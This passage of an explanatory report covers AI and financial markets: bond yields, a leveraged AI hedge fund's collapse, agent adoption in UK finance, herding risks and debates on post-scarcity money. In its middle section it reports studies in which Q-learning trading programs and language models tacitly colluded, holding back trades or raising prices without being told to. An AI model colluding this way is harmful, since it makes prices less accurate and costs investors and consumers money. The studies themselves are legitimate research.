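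Some investors see signs of AI in bond yields. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank told Reuters in August that the bond market might be reflecting a better productivity cycle from AI investment (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, and some 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity, according to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026). The strategists thought inflation and government deficits mattered more.

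ING estimates that hopes for AI productivity would account for 0.14 points of a one-percentage-point rise in yields. Chow and colleagues found that an extra point of expected growth is associated with a real rate about half a point higher. By that measure, 0.14 points implies about a quarter of a point of extra growth a year, roughly a hundredth of the increase they would call transformative. We should treat ING's split with caution, because all these causes affect the same yields at the same time. The level of yields also suggests that markets expect only a modest effect from AI, since the ten-year real yield was about 2.9% in October, compared with a peak of 4% during the dot-com boom.

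Many bond investors prefer to explain the rise in yields by hyperscalers' borrowing, since buyers demand higher yields to absorb the extra supply of bonds. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Manoukian said that AI-related issuance could reach half of the US Treasury's issuance of interest-paying bonds by the end of the year. ING attributed only about a quarter of AI's share of the rise to this borrowing. The explanation also fits Europe less well. Al Cattermole of Mirabaud Asset Management told Reuters that spending on defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more there.

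Governments have been borrowing heavily too. The US deficit was on course for about $1.9 trillion in 2026, or 6% of output, while France's was about 5% and Britain's 4%. The economist Robin Brooks thinks deficits are the main cause, because investors want extra return for lending to governments whose debts keep growing. He points out that corporate borrowing is not nearly as high by historical standards as it was in the technology boom of the early 2000s.

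### Two weeks in which AI shares and bonds came apart

Brooks (2026) tried to separate the explanations with a natural experiment in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. After the US midterm elections in November, AI shares fell as investors worried about tighter rules and permits for data centres. Brooks reasoned that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should have dropped too.

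Brooks looked at the ten-year forward rate ten years ahead, which is the interest rate that bond prices imply for the decade starting ten years from now. If a ten-year bond yields 5% and a twenty-year bond yields 5.5%, the second decade has to yield about 6% to bring the average up to 5.5%. The two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the forward rate did not. He concluded that deficits were keeping it high.

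Long-term government bond yields, which had risen earlier, fell during the October "AI scare". Bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, dropped below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030, against a projected $3.6 trillion. On 15 October the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.10, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, took the fall in yields as support for his view that the earlier rise largely reflected expectations of strong growth.

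To compare the October figures roughly with Brooks's, we can treat both bonds as making a single payment at the end. On that basis, the implied rate for the last twenty of the thirty years fell by about 0.105 points, so distant rates fell along with near ones in October but not in November. The October fall also fits the borrowing explanation, since lenders who doubt that data centres will pay for themselves will finance fewer of them. Matt King of Satori Insights had predicted in August that real yields would keep rising until they cut off the borrowing that was pushing them up.

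A single week of data can be evidence against a large, immediate effect. If AI optimism were adding a full percentage point to distant yields and a sell-off removed a fifth of that optimism, yields should drop by 0.2 points, which would be easy to see. A drop of 0.02 points couldn't be distinguished from the effects of other news. In the week Brooks discussed, for example, news that the US economy had added 165,000 jobs, when forecasters expected 70,000, pushed yields up.

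The channel that Kung and colleagues propose also complicates Brooks's argument. If AI growth would improve the government's finances, bad news for AI makes government debt look riskier. That added risk would raise long-term yields while weaker growth prospects lowered them, so the forward rate might not move even if AI mattered a good deal. Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 dates to get a result that was only moderately secure, so neither the October nor the November evidence can settle the question. Deficits and a strong economy probably explain more of the 2026 rise than AI does. Current yields can be explained without assuming that investors expect growth of 10%, let alone 30%.

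### A hedge fund that bet on superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought markets were badly underrating AI. In 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting artificial general intelligence within a few years, and he gave his hedge fund the same name. Fortune (2026) reported that by 2025 the fund controlled over $1.5 billion, with early money from the founders of the payments company Stripe. It bought shares in suppliers to the AI boom, such as the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and SanDisk. The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, according to 李's *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*. Estimates of its peak size range from over $20 billion to $45 billion.

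Borrowing had magnified the gains. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, relays a report that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. An investor who adds $300 of borrowed money to $100 of her own and buys shares doubles her money if the shares rise by 25% and loses all of it if they fall by 25%.

In July 2026 investors grew nervous about the cost of AI infrastructure, and memory-chip shares fell by about 30%. The fund's banks asked for more collateral. The fund sold shares to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and led the banks to ask for still more. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and sold the same shares short, betting that it would have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run.

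On 30 July Citadel, Ken Griffin's much larger investment firm, bought most of the fund's public shares, about $16 billion worth, at more than 10% below the market price. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) reported in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* that Citadel took only the shares the fund had bought with borrowed money. The fund kept the rest and a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion, which is probably why it survived.

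The fund lost 67% in July but was still up about 80% for the year. $100 invested in January would have grown to $539 by the end of June and shrunk to about $178 a month later. Somebody who joined at the end of June would have had $33 left of each $100, so the year's gains went mainly to early investors.

The shares recovered once the forced selling stopped, starting with a rally on the day of the sale that *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) attributed to the removal of a forced seller. Citadel's flagship fund gained 5.9% in July (The Daily Upside, *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book*), and Citadel later closed the positions at a profit (Risk.net, *Hedge fund of the year*, 2026). The US markets regulator has since subpoenaed banks about the fund's trading, Fortune (2026) reported in August, though such inquiries can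 end without action.

"Limits to arbitrage" are the obstacles that stop well-informed investors from correcting a wrong price. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth $300 in two years, but drops to $70 on the way. An investor who paid cash triples her money, but one who borrowed three dollars for each of her own has nothing left by the time the share falls to $75, even though her forecast was just as good. Even without debt, a fund manager may have to sell early if clients withdraw their money after a bad quarter. Prices can therefore stay wrong for years because the investors who recognize the error run out of money to trade on it.

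Aschenbrenner may or may not be one of those people. The rebound suggests that forced sales had pushed some shares too low for a few days, which has no bearing on when superintelligence will arrive. While the fund was growing, its purchases with borrowed money would also have helped push AI shares up, possibly above what they were worth. So neither the boom in the first half of the year nor the crash in July purely reflects what investors believe about AI.

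### The November letter

On 24 November Aschenbrenner told investors in a 167-page letter that the fund had lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was up 88.5% for the year through September (Dina, 2026, *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia*). The fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, and Aschenbrenner is hiring a chief risk officer.

Even so, his forecasts became bolder. He expects about three years' worth of AI progress in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) reports his prediction that by the end of 2027, the leading labs will have combined revenue of more than $1 trillion a year, and over 400 S&P 500 companies may be of limited value. Nvidia, he wrote, "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years" if AI systems keep speeding up AI research.

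He also expects heavy losses on assets that people usually buy for safety, according to a hostile summary in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless* (Landymore, 2026). Long-term bonds would lose nearly all their value. The price of gold would collapse if AI made it possible to mine asteroids in the early 2030s. Property would lose value because robots could build cheaply almost anywhere, so being close to existing buildings would be worth less.

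His forecast for bonds is the best supported, because a large rise in real rates would have the effect he predicts. His forecast for gold depends on a particular feat of engineering within a decade. Cheap construction would certainly lower the value of existing buildings, but it could raise the value of the land beneath them, because a good site would then support more building for the same money. His argument about property therefore works only if location stops mattering.

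Most investors plainly do not share these views. In late September the S&P 500 was within 1% of its record high, which would make no sense if most investors expected four-fifths of its companies to lose most of their value. The fund can no longer put much pressure on those prices. As long as it isn't selling short, it can act on its most pessimistic forecasts mainly by avoiding the assets concerned.

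### Bets that cannot pay

Market prices may not reflect some futures even if investors take them seriously. What people will pay for an asset depends on how much money it would bring in each possible future and how much they would value extra money there. Extra money would be worth nothing after human extinction, because nobody would be left to value it, or in a world where everyone already had everything they wanted. Even if a share would pay a million pounds in either future, that would add nothing to its price today.

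Suppose investors see a 70% chance that the world will be ordinary in thirty years, a 20% chance that money will be useless and a 10% chance that humanity will be extinct. A bond that matures then is worth 70% of what it would be if the ordinary world were certain, which adds about 1.2 percentage points to its annual yield. Shares that pay out on the same date also lose 30% of their value. Their price relative to the bond therefore depends only on the ordinary world and provides no information about the other two outcomes.

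Andrews and Farboodi tested this by comparing ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds that mature on the same date. If AI releases had changed only how likely investors thought extinction or unlimited plenty was, the ratio of the two bonds' prices would have stayed the same. The ratio shifted for bonds with maturities of about nine years or more, so investors must also have changed their expectations about futures in which money still matters, perhaps about inflation.

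Bond yields can in principle reveal how likely savers think extreme futures are, but traders have little reason to correct those yields if savers are wrong. A trader who fears extinction more than others do gains from shorting long-term bonds only if others come to share her view while she can still spend the money. She could instead take out a thirty-year loan and spend it now. That bet pays off because she gets to spend the money whether or not others come to agree with her, but no bank will lend her much more than her income and house can support, so her view will barely affect the market.

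The same reasoning applies to a future of plenty only if money becomes useless there. If some things stay scarce and people can still own them, shares in the winning AI companies could be worth more than ever, and today's prices should reflect that chance. Aschenbrenner, for example, is reportedly saving up to buy galaxies, which assumes that they will be sold for money.

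## What becomes of banks, funds and exchanges when AI does the trading?

Market prices are evidence of what investors expect from AI, but AI systems are also starting to do some of the work that produces those prices. As they take over more of this work, some financial institutions may lose their purpose and others may become more important.

### How much of the work AI already does

In 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 firms about AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% used it. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a task in several steps. Most agents supported human decisions. Of the firms, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with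 broad autonomy.

Agents for coding and office work were the most common, so AI has probably gone furthest in research and administration. It has gone less far in dealing with customers, where 16% of the firms used agents for automated communications and 34% either did or planned to within a year. No more than 9% expected to use them within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, presumably including loans.

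The largest trading firms are cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Computers have traded for decades, mostly by following rules that people wrote, and programs that learn their own rules are newer. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a Nasdaq order type that uses such a program and has US regulators' approval.

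The British figures are self-reported by a small sample of firms. A global survey found that about 21% of financial firms had moved beyond pilot projects with AI agents. The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* suggests that most of these are probably young technology companies.

Households may hand decisions to AI faster than banks do. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents that act for their users, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dots can make purchases through any accounts a user connects. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday) describes agents that find products, negotiate the purchase and pay.

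If someone asks an AI agent for a cheap flight to Lisbon and it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month, the loss could fall on the customer, the agent's developer, the airline or the customer's bank. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, considers such liability questions unresolved. Firms will need to establish which system started a payment, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. Some firms have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

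The FCA plans to use its existing rules to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing that involves AI agents, its chief data officer told Reuters in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). That works well for agents that a bank runs, but it is less clear whom the rules would cover when a customer brings an agent from a company that isn't a financial firm.

Agents may also manage money for banks. *From prompts to payments* describes experiments in which an agent handled a series of cash-management tasks in a simulated version of the system banks use to pay each other. The agent passed unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a human. A real fraudster who had studied the agent would be much harder for it to handle than a simulation.

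### Why research has to pay

Funds and banks employ analysts to work out what assets are worth, and when they trade on the answer, prices move towards it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that this process cannot be perfect as long as information costs money.

Suppose a mining company's shares trade at £100, and a geological survey costing £10,000 would reveal whether they are worth £90 or £110. If the price already reflected everything the survey could reveal, an investor who paid for it would have nothing to trade on and would lose the £10,000. Nobody would therefore pay for the survey, and with nobody trading on its findings, the price could not reflect them.

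If the price reflected none of the findings, an investor who commissioned the survey could make £10 on every share she traded before the price moved, or £50,000 on 5,000 shares. Other investors would notice such profits and pay for surveys too, until the profit from research only just covered its cost. In this example, that happens when the price she trades at is still £2 away from the true value, on average.

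Her profit comes largely from what economists call noise traders, people who trade for unrelated reasons, such as a pensioner who sells shares to fix a roof. They also help hide what she knows, because when the price rises, other investors cannot tell whether a buyer has seen a good survey or has inherited money to invest.

Grossman and Stiglitz derived how accurate the price would be. Let c be the cost of research and a be investors' aversion to risk. When some investors pay for research and others rely on the price,

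(uncertainty given the price) / (uncertainty given the research) = e^(2ac),

where uncertainty means the variance of the asset's value. If ac is 0.1, investors who see only the price face about 22% more variance than those who did the research. If AI cuts the cost of research by 90%, they face only about 2% more. Prices become more accurate, and the profit from research shrinks along with its cost.

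If research became cheap enough, everyone would buy it, and it would no longer give anyone an advantage over other investors. Investors could still earn something from noise traders and from bearing risks that others want to avoid. But investors as a group own the whole market, so their average return before fees is the market's return. If everyone had an equally good adviser, a fund that charged 1% a year for its skill would leave its clients about 1% a year behind the market, on average.

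Some facts would still be expensive to obtain, however cheap analysis became. An AI system can read all of a mining company's accounts for pennies, but someone still has to pay for drilling to find out how much ore is in the ground. Investors could still profit from facts that others do not have, or from running a stronger model than their rivals can afford. If everyone gave up research and bought the whole market, prices would soon become inaccurate enough to make research profitable again.

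The accuracy of prices depends only partly on the cost of information. If only a few traders have the information, they may profit more by keeping most of it out of the price.

### Trading programs that collude without agreeing to

Dou and colleagues studied this in a simulated market. Each round has a new asset, whose value becomes public when the round ends. Two or more speculators know that value from the start. They trade alongside noise traders, who place random orders, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker, the dealer who takes the other side of everyone's trades, sees the total orders and sets the price. It tries to keep the price close to the asset's value without holding too much of the asset.

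A simpler market shows why speculators might hold back. Two speculators know that an asset is worth £110. Its price starts at £100 and rises by £1 for every 1,000 units they buy between them. If they compete, each buys about 3,333 units, the price reaches £106.67 and each makes about £11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price stops at £105 and each makes £12,500. Restraint earns them both more, but it leaves the price £5 below the true value instead of £3.33. It is fragile, because either of them could make about £14,100 by buying 3,750 units instead, leaving the other with about £9,400.

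Human speculators would normally need some understanding between them to resist that temptation. Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit, now and later, each size of order will bring in each situation. A situation consists of the last round's price and value and the current value. After each trade, the program updates one entry in the table:

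new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ is the weight given to future profit. With α at 0.1 and ρ at 0.95, an old estimate of 50, a profit of 20 and a best next estimate of 60 give a new estimate of 52.7. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time. It cannot communicate with the other programs and has no information about whom it is trading against.

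The programs still learned to earn more than they would have by competing, across a wide range of markets. They did so in two ways. The first appeared in markets with few noise traders and many investors who ignored news, where the programs came to use the price as a signal. At first they traded aggressively, because large orders had earned well while the other programs were acting at random. Once all of them traded aggressively, profits fell. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learned that smaller orders earned more after rounds in which the price had moved only moderately. Small orders kept the price moves moderate, which led to more small orders. After a large price move, all the programs went back to aggressive trading for a while. This punished whichever program had broken the pattern, though none had planned it.

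In markets with a lot of noise trading, or with few investors who ignored news, prices revealed too little about the other programs' orders for this to work. The programs in these markets colluded because of a flaw in how they learned. Sometimes noise traders bought at the same time as a program, which pushed the price up and caused a heavy loss on a large order. The program then sharply lowered its estimate of the profit from large orders and rarely tried them again, so the estimate stayed too low. When luck made large orders look too good, the program kept placing them and soon corrected its estimate. Bad luck therefore had a more lasting effect than good luck, and all the programs became too cautious. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

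More collusion of either kind made prices less accurate and made it harder to trade without moving them. Both kinds were worse when there were fewer informed speculators, so the number of independent traders matters as well as their ability.

US competition law focuses on communication or shared intent, so it may not cover this behaviour. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the paper itself denies there was one. He has a point about the word, particularly where the programs were just bad at learning, but investors who trade at less accurate prices lose money whatever the behaviour is called. A better objection is that real markets don't have a fixed set of speculators. Unusually high profits would attract new traders, and the programs would be less able to collude as the number of traders grew.

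Q-learning programs are also much simpler than language models, which can reason about their rivals from the first round. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) tested language models on pricing goods rather than trading shares. The models set prices for competing sellers and soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on the prices they set.

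In *Project Logos* (2026), the BIS is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulated market where they can test language models as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to know how the models interpret news and allocate money, and what makes them more or less likely to trade in the same direction. The project was still under way in late 2026.

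### When many models sell at once

Collusion requires programs to respond to one another, but similar models could also cause trouble just by giving the same answer to the same question. Suppose 100 funds each have a 5% chance of selling their shares on any given day. If they decide independently, about five sell on a typical day, and more than twelve sell less than once in 500 days. If they all rely on one model, none sells on 95% of days and all 100 sell on the rest. The average is still five a day, but few markets could absorb all 100 selling at once.

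Selling then causes more selling. Falling prices give the models new reasons to sell, and lenders demand more collateral from funds that have borrowed, as happened to Situational Awareness in July. If the dealers who would normally buy are running similar models, they may stop offering prices just when sellers need them. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

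Funds can herd without AI. Hedge funds often borrow heavily to follow similar strategies. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), they amplified swings in British government bond yields when they cut their borrowing during the Middle East conflict. The markets coped, but AI could make such episodes faster and bring in people who have never traded this way. There is little direct evidence so far that it has. Funds that use the same model can still differ in their clients, holdings and instructions, and some may see a crash as a chance to buy.

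Consumer agents are more likely to cause trouble with bank deposits. Most people leave savings in accounts that pay poor interest because moving them is a nuisance, and banks depend on this when they lend for years at a time. An agent could check rates every hour and move the money for its owner. If a million agents read the same rumour about a bank, the bank could lose deposits within minutes. Business Quarter reports the committee's view that faster movements of deposits and investments could leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent does what its owner intended. Aligning each agent better with its owner would not solve this, because moving the money is in each owner's interest.

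Financial firms also depend on the same few suppliers. In the British survey, three providers accounted for 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships, and outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood those outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网. A faulty update could therefore cause many firms to miscalculate their risks at the same time. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists heavy reliance on a few suppliers among the risks.

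The Bank of England became more concerned about AI during 2026. In March its Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*). In April, after a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, deputy governor Sarah Breeden replied that it was already running simulations, with a focus on herding (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In June she said that keeping "a human in the loop for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). In November the Financial Policy Committee cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, both individually and when they interact,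 but it still considered their use in the most important financial functions to be limited (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, November 2026).

The committee wants safeguards to increase as firms give their agents more powers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, including management oversight, model controls, testing and incident response plans. In the British survey, 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously.

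Good practice within each firm can prevent many failures, but it is a weak defence against herding. A model that sells when prices fall may be prudent for one fund and would pass that fund's tests. The danger becomes visible only when someone adds up what a hundred funds would do on the same day. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, predicts that risks will shift from harm within one firm to harm across the system as firms and consumers delegate more to AI. Regulators would therefore need to know which firms use which models, and to test those models together, as Project Logos is trying to do. Exchanges can already halt trading after a very large fall, which gives people time to intervene, but a halt does not make the models any less alike.

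### Human limits and legal promises

Brokers, analysts and fund managers mostly earn their fees because other people lack time, knowledge or access. A dentist with £50,000 to invest cannot read the accounts of 500 companies or phone round for the best price. An AI adviser could do both at little cost, so these professions are the most exposed to replacement. Some of their jobs may survive because clients want a person to talk to in a crash, or because the law requires a named person to answer for what a firm does. Those jobs would employ far fewer people than finance does now.

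Banks are harder to classify because they both lend and take deposits. Judging whether a bakery will repay its loan is a problem of limited knowledge, and AI may well do it better than a loan officer, while taking deposits depends on keeping a promise to return the money. Exchanges already match orders by computer. They mainly offer a single place where buyers can expect to find sellers, and rules that bind both. Capable AI agents could trade directly with each other, but they too would find better prices where many others were trading.

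Settlement is when the buyer's money and the seller's shares change hands. One side could deliver and the other go bankrupt before paying. Settlement systems reduce this risk by making both transfers together, and the law makes the transfers final so that creditors cannot undo them later. An AI trading for the buyer could not give her that protection, however intelligent it was. The Bank of England (2026) reports to Parliament on its supervision of such systems under the Banking Act 2009 and other laws. New technology can change how these systems work while their legal basis stays the same. In one prototype, digital tokens made payments faster and allowed conditional payments "without changing the legal nature of money", according to the Bank of England's *Wholesale experiments programme*.

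Custodians hold shares and bonds on behalf of their owners. Software can keep the records, but the owners also need the law to recognise that the assets are theirs if the custodian or the fund manager fails. Deposit insurance likewise depends on savers believing that someone will pay them if their bank cannot. A superintelligence might predict a bank's failure years ahead, but savers would still need someone to repay them. Insurance may even become more useful as consumer agents spread, because an agent acting for a fully insured saver has less reason to join a run, though it could still move the money for a slightly higher interest rate.

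Courts will have to decide who pays for the ticket to Lisbon. An AI system might draft a fairer and clearer judgment than a human judge could, and governments may eventually let it. Even then, the airline or the developer would pay only if the law recognised the judgment and the state was prepared to enforce it.

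## Would material abundance make money unnecessary?

Courts and settlement systems protect people's claims to things, and those claims matter because things are scarce. Some technologists expect AI and robots to end that scarcity. If everyone could have whatever they wanted, nobody would need to pay for it, and money would lose its purpose.

### The case for a world without money

In July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicted, "Money won't matter in 2036." He argued in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that people want money only for what it buys, such as food, housing and transport. In his view, vast numbers of robots, directed by AI far more capable than people, would make the economy "quasi-infinite". Once they supplied more than anyone could consume, people would have no use for money. Musk accepts that people will need money until then,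 and that a world war or a pandemic could prevent this outcome.

*Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Musk has described wages as "a database for labor allocation". When welders are scarce, higher pay draws people into welding. If robots did all the welding, wages would no longer be needed for that purpose.

OpenAI has been more cautious. The operating agreement of its for-profit company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure what money would be for once AGI existed (quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. OpenAI has since become a more ordinary investment. It replaced its capped-profit structure with conventional shares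 in October 2025 (OpenAI's *Our structure*) and filed confidentially to go public in June 2026 (Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*).

The case for abundance depends on robots building robots. Il Foglio (2026), in a sympathetic account of Musk's forecast, describes artificial brains that design and artificial bodies that build, transport and repair. Suppose a robot costs £20,000, of which £4,000 pays for energy and materials and £16,000 for human work. Robots then take over that work, and making one robot uses up a tenth of another robot's working life. Leaving aside interest and profit, the cost P of a robot is now

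P = 4,000 + 0.1P,

which gives about £4,444. Robots can also dig the mines and build the power stations, so energy and materials get cheaper too. Eventually, most of the remaining cost is what the owners of ore, fuel and building sites charge for them. If robots could double their own numbers every year, a million of them would become about a billion in ten years.

A finite output would be enough to make money useless, as long as it exceeded what people would take if everything were free. Nobody pays for air at sea level, because there is more than everyone wants to breathe. The strongest version of Musk's claim is that meals, clothes and houses will become as abundant as air.

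Some of his other statements fit this poorly. He wants the US Treasury to send people cheques, which he calls a "universal high income", and he expects falling prices to be a bigger problem than inflation. Both assume that things still have prices. In 2025 he suggested that a future currency might be measured in watts, according to IT之家's *马斯克预言到2036年金钱将不再重要* (2026), but counting energy would have little point if everyone had as much as they wanted. The cheques are consistent with the forecast if they are a temporary measure. They would still be essential, because someone with no income can't afford even very cheap food. The investor Vinod Khosla similarly replied that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

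The date is the easiest part of the forecast to dispute, but the argument about money would be the same if abundance arrived in 2056 instead. Musk himself says that electricity and cooling currently limit AI, followed closely by chips. The Daily Economy's *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless* objects that such forecasts overlook how long it takes to replace old equipment and spread new technology.

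### What robots cannot make more of

Economists call something scarce if people would want more of it than exists if it were free. A billion tonnes of copper is scarce if people have uses for two billion. Scarcity therefore depends on how much people want as well as how much there is, so even a huge increase in output might not end it.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard used this reasoning against an earlier prediction by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that money would end. *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money* (Hibbard, 2012) names three things that would keep their economic value among minds far superior to ours: "intelligent matter", influence over public policy, and land on Earth. Intelligent matter today means human brains, and might later include hardware that people add to them. If even a few people want unlimited amounts of it, any finite supply will fall short. Hibbard also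 mentioned usable energy, certain chemical elements and paintings by Vermeer.

Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University, gave Musk much the same answer in 2026. He says in LUSEM's *Musk, Marx and a future without money* that robots might build millions of homes but can't create unlimited land in central Stockholm or London. People's time and attention would also stay limited. He adds in Gudmundsson's *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (2026) that not everyone who wants a beach plot, a Van Gogh or a particular vintage of wine can have one. He still takes Musk's idea seriously and accepts that many digital services can be shared with almost unlimited numbers of people.

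Some of these examples would stay scarce longer than others. Better transport could bring more homes within reach of central London, and mines in space might supply more metal. But however much the economy produces, only one household can have the best view in a city, and only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything.

Original objects are scarce because people care about where they came from. Even if a robot copied a Vermeer so well that no expert could tell the difference, collectors would still want the one Vermeer painted. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When Imas and his colleagues told people there would be 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its extra value,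 but the value of the AI-made one did not change. Imas suggests that people were paying for a connection with the artist. But one experiment with art prints is not enough to predict how much people would spend on such things in a very rich society, and Imas says economists lack the data to predict it.

Computing power could become more or less expensive as supply grows. Patel pointed out in the same interview that renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips costs more than it did three years ago, although better chips now exist and the world has far more computing power. Smarter models have made each hour on a chip more useful. Over the longer history of computing, though, the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. So supply can grow faster than demand for a long time, until somebody finds a valuable new use.

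### Why abundant goods make land expensive

If people spend a constant share of their income on land, making other goods abundant raises the price of land in terms of those goods. For example, an island with 100 households and 100 equal plots of land might produce 9,000 baskets of goods a year, with people spending 10% of their income on rent. The other 90% buys the 9,000 baskets, so total income is worth 10,000 baskets and total rent is worth 1,000, or 10 baskets a year for each plot.

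Robots then raise output a thousandfold, to 9 million baskets. Total rent rises to 1 million baskets, and each plot now costs 10,000. The average household has a thousand times as many goods, but no more land than before. (The price of buying a plot outright also rises a thousandfold if interest rates and expected growth end up where they started.)

A household whose income rises only a hundredfold does worse. It used to have 90 baskets and one plot, and now has 9,000 baskets but can rent only a tenth of a plot unless it gives up more of its goods. It is much richer by any ordinary measure of consumption, but money would still matter a great deal to it because it may have to leave the island.

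The same example illustrates Musk's falling prices. If islanders spent £10,000 a year in total both before and after the boom, the price of a basket would fall from £1 to a tenth of a penny, but a plot would still cost £10.

The result depends on how easily goods can replace land. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 when people spend constant shares of income on each. If σ stays constant and goods become 1,000 times as plentiful while the amount of land is fixed, the price of land in goods rises by a factor of

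1,000^(1/σ).

If σ is 2, perhaps because a good virtual beach is nearly as pleasant as a real one, land becomes only about 32 times as expensive. If σ is 0.5, land becomes a million times as expensive, and rent takes up most of people's income.

Suppose Musk is right and people get all the manufactured goods they could want. Giving some away would be no sacrifice, so the goods would be worthless as payment for land. People would still compete for land, and they could spend all their money on it. Money would therefore still be needed to buy land long after it became unnecessary for buying manufactured goods.

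### Could people ever have enough?

Law professors and philosophers who write about the far future sometimes imagine a "post-scarcity" society, in which everyone can satisfy every preference, not just those for manufactured goods. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib give two reasons to doubt that such a society will arrive.

Their first reason is that wants might get ever closer to full satisfaction without reaching it. Suppose someone who consumes an amount c has satisfied a fraction c / (1 + c) of her wants. She is 90% satisfied at 9 units and 99.9% satisfied at 999 units, but she never reaches 100%, so another unit always does her some good. If she can have either a larger garden or a longer holiday, she still has a reason to choose carefully, even though she is almost fully satisfied.

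This refutes the argument that satisfaction must be complete merely because it has an upper limit, but it does not show that the remaining choices would be worth the trouble of running a market. Going from 1 unit to 2 raises her satisfaction by about 17 percentage points, while going from 999 to 1,000 raises it by about a ten-thousandth of a point. She might reasonably prefer to take whatever was nearest and stop looking at prices. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make trading almost free, so they could answer that even tiny gains would justify a trade. Her AI agent could swap the garden for the holiday without bothering her.

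People may also stop wanting more of some goods altogether. Few would take a second tonne of salt, even as a gift. They are less likely to stop wanting more consumption overall, because new kinds of goods keep appearing. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, told Patel to imagine a Mongolian centuries ago predicting the effects of automation. The Mongolian might have expected people to get enough horses, yogurt and yurts and then spend everything else on singers, but people found many other things to buy.

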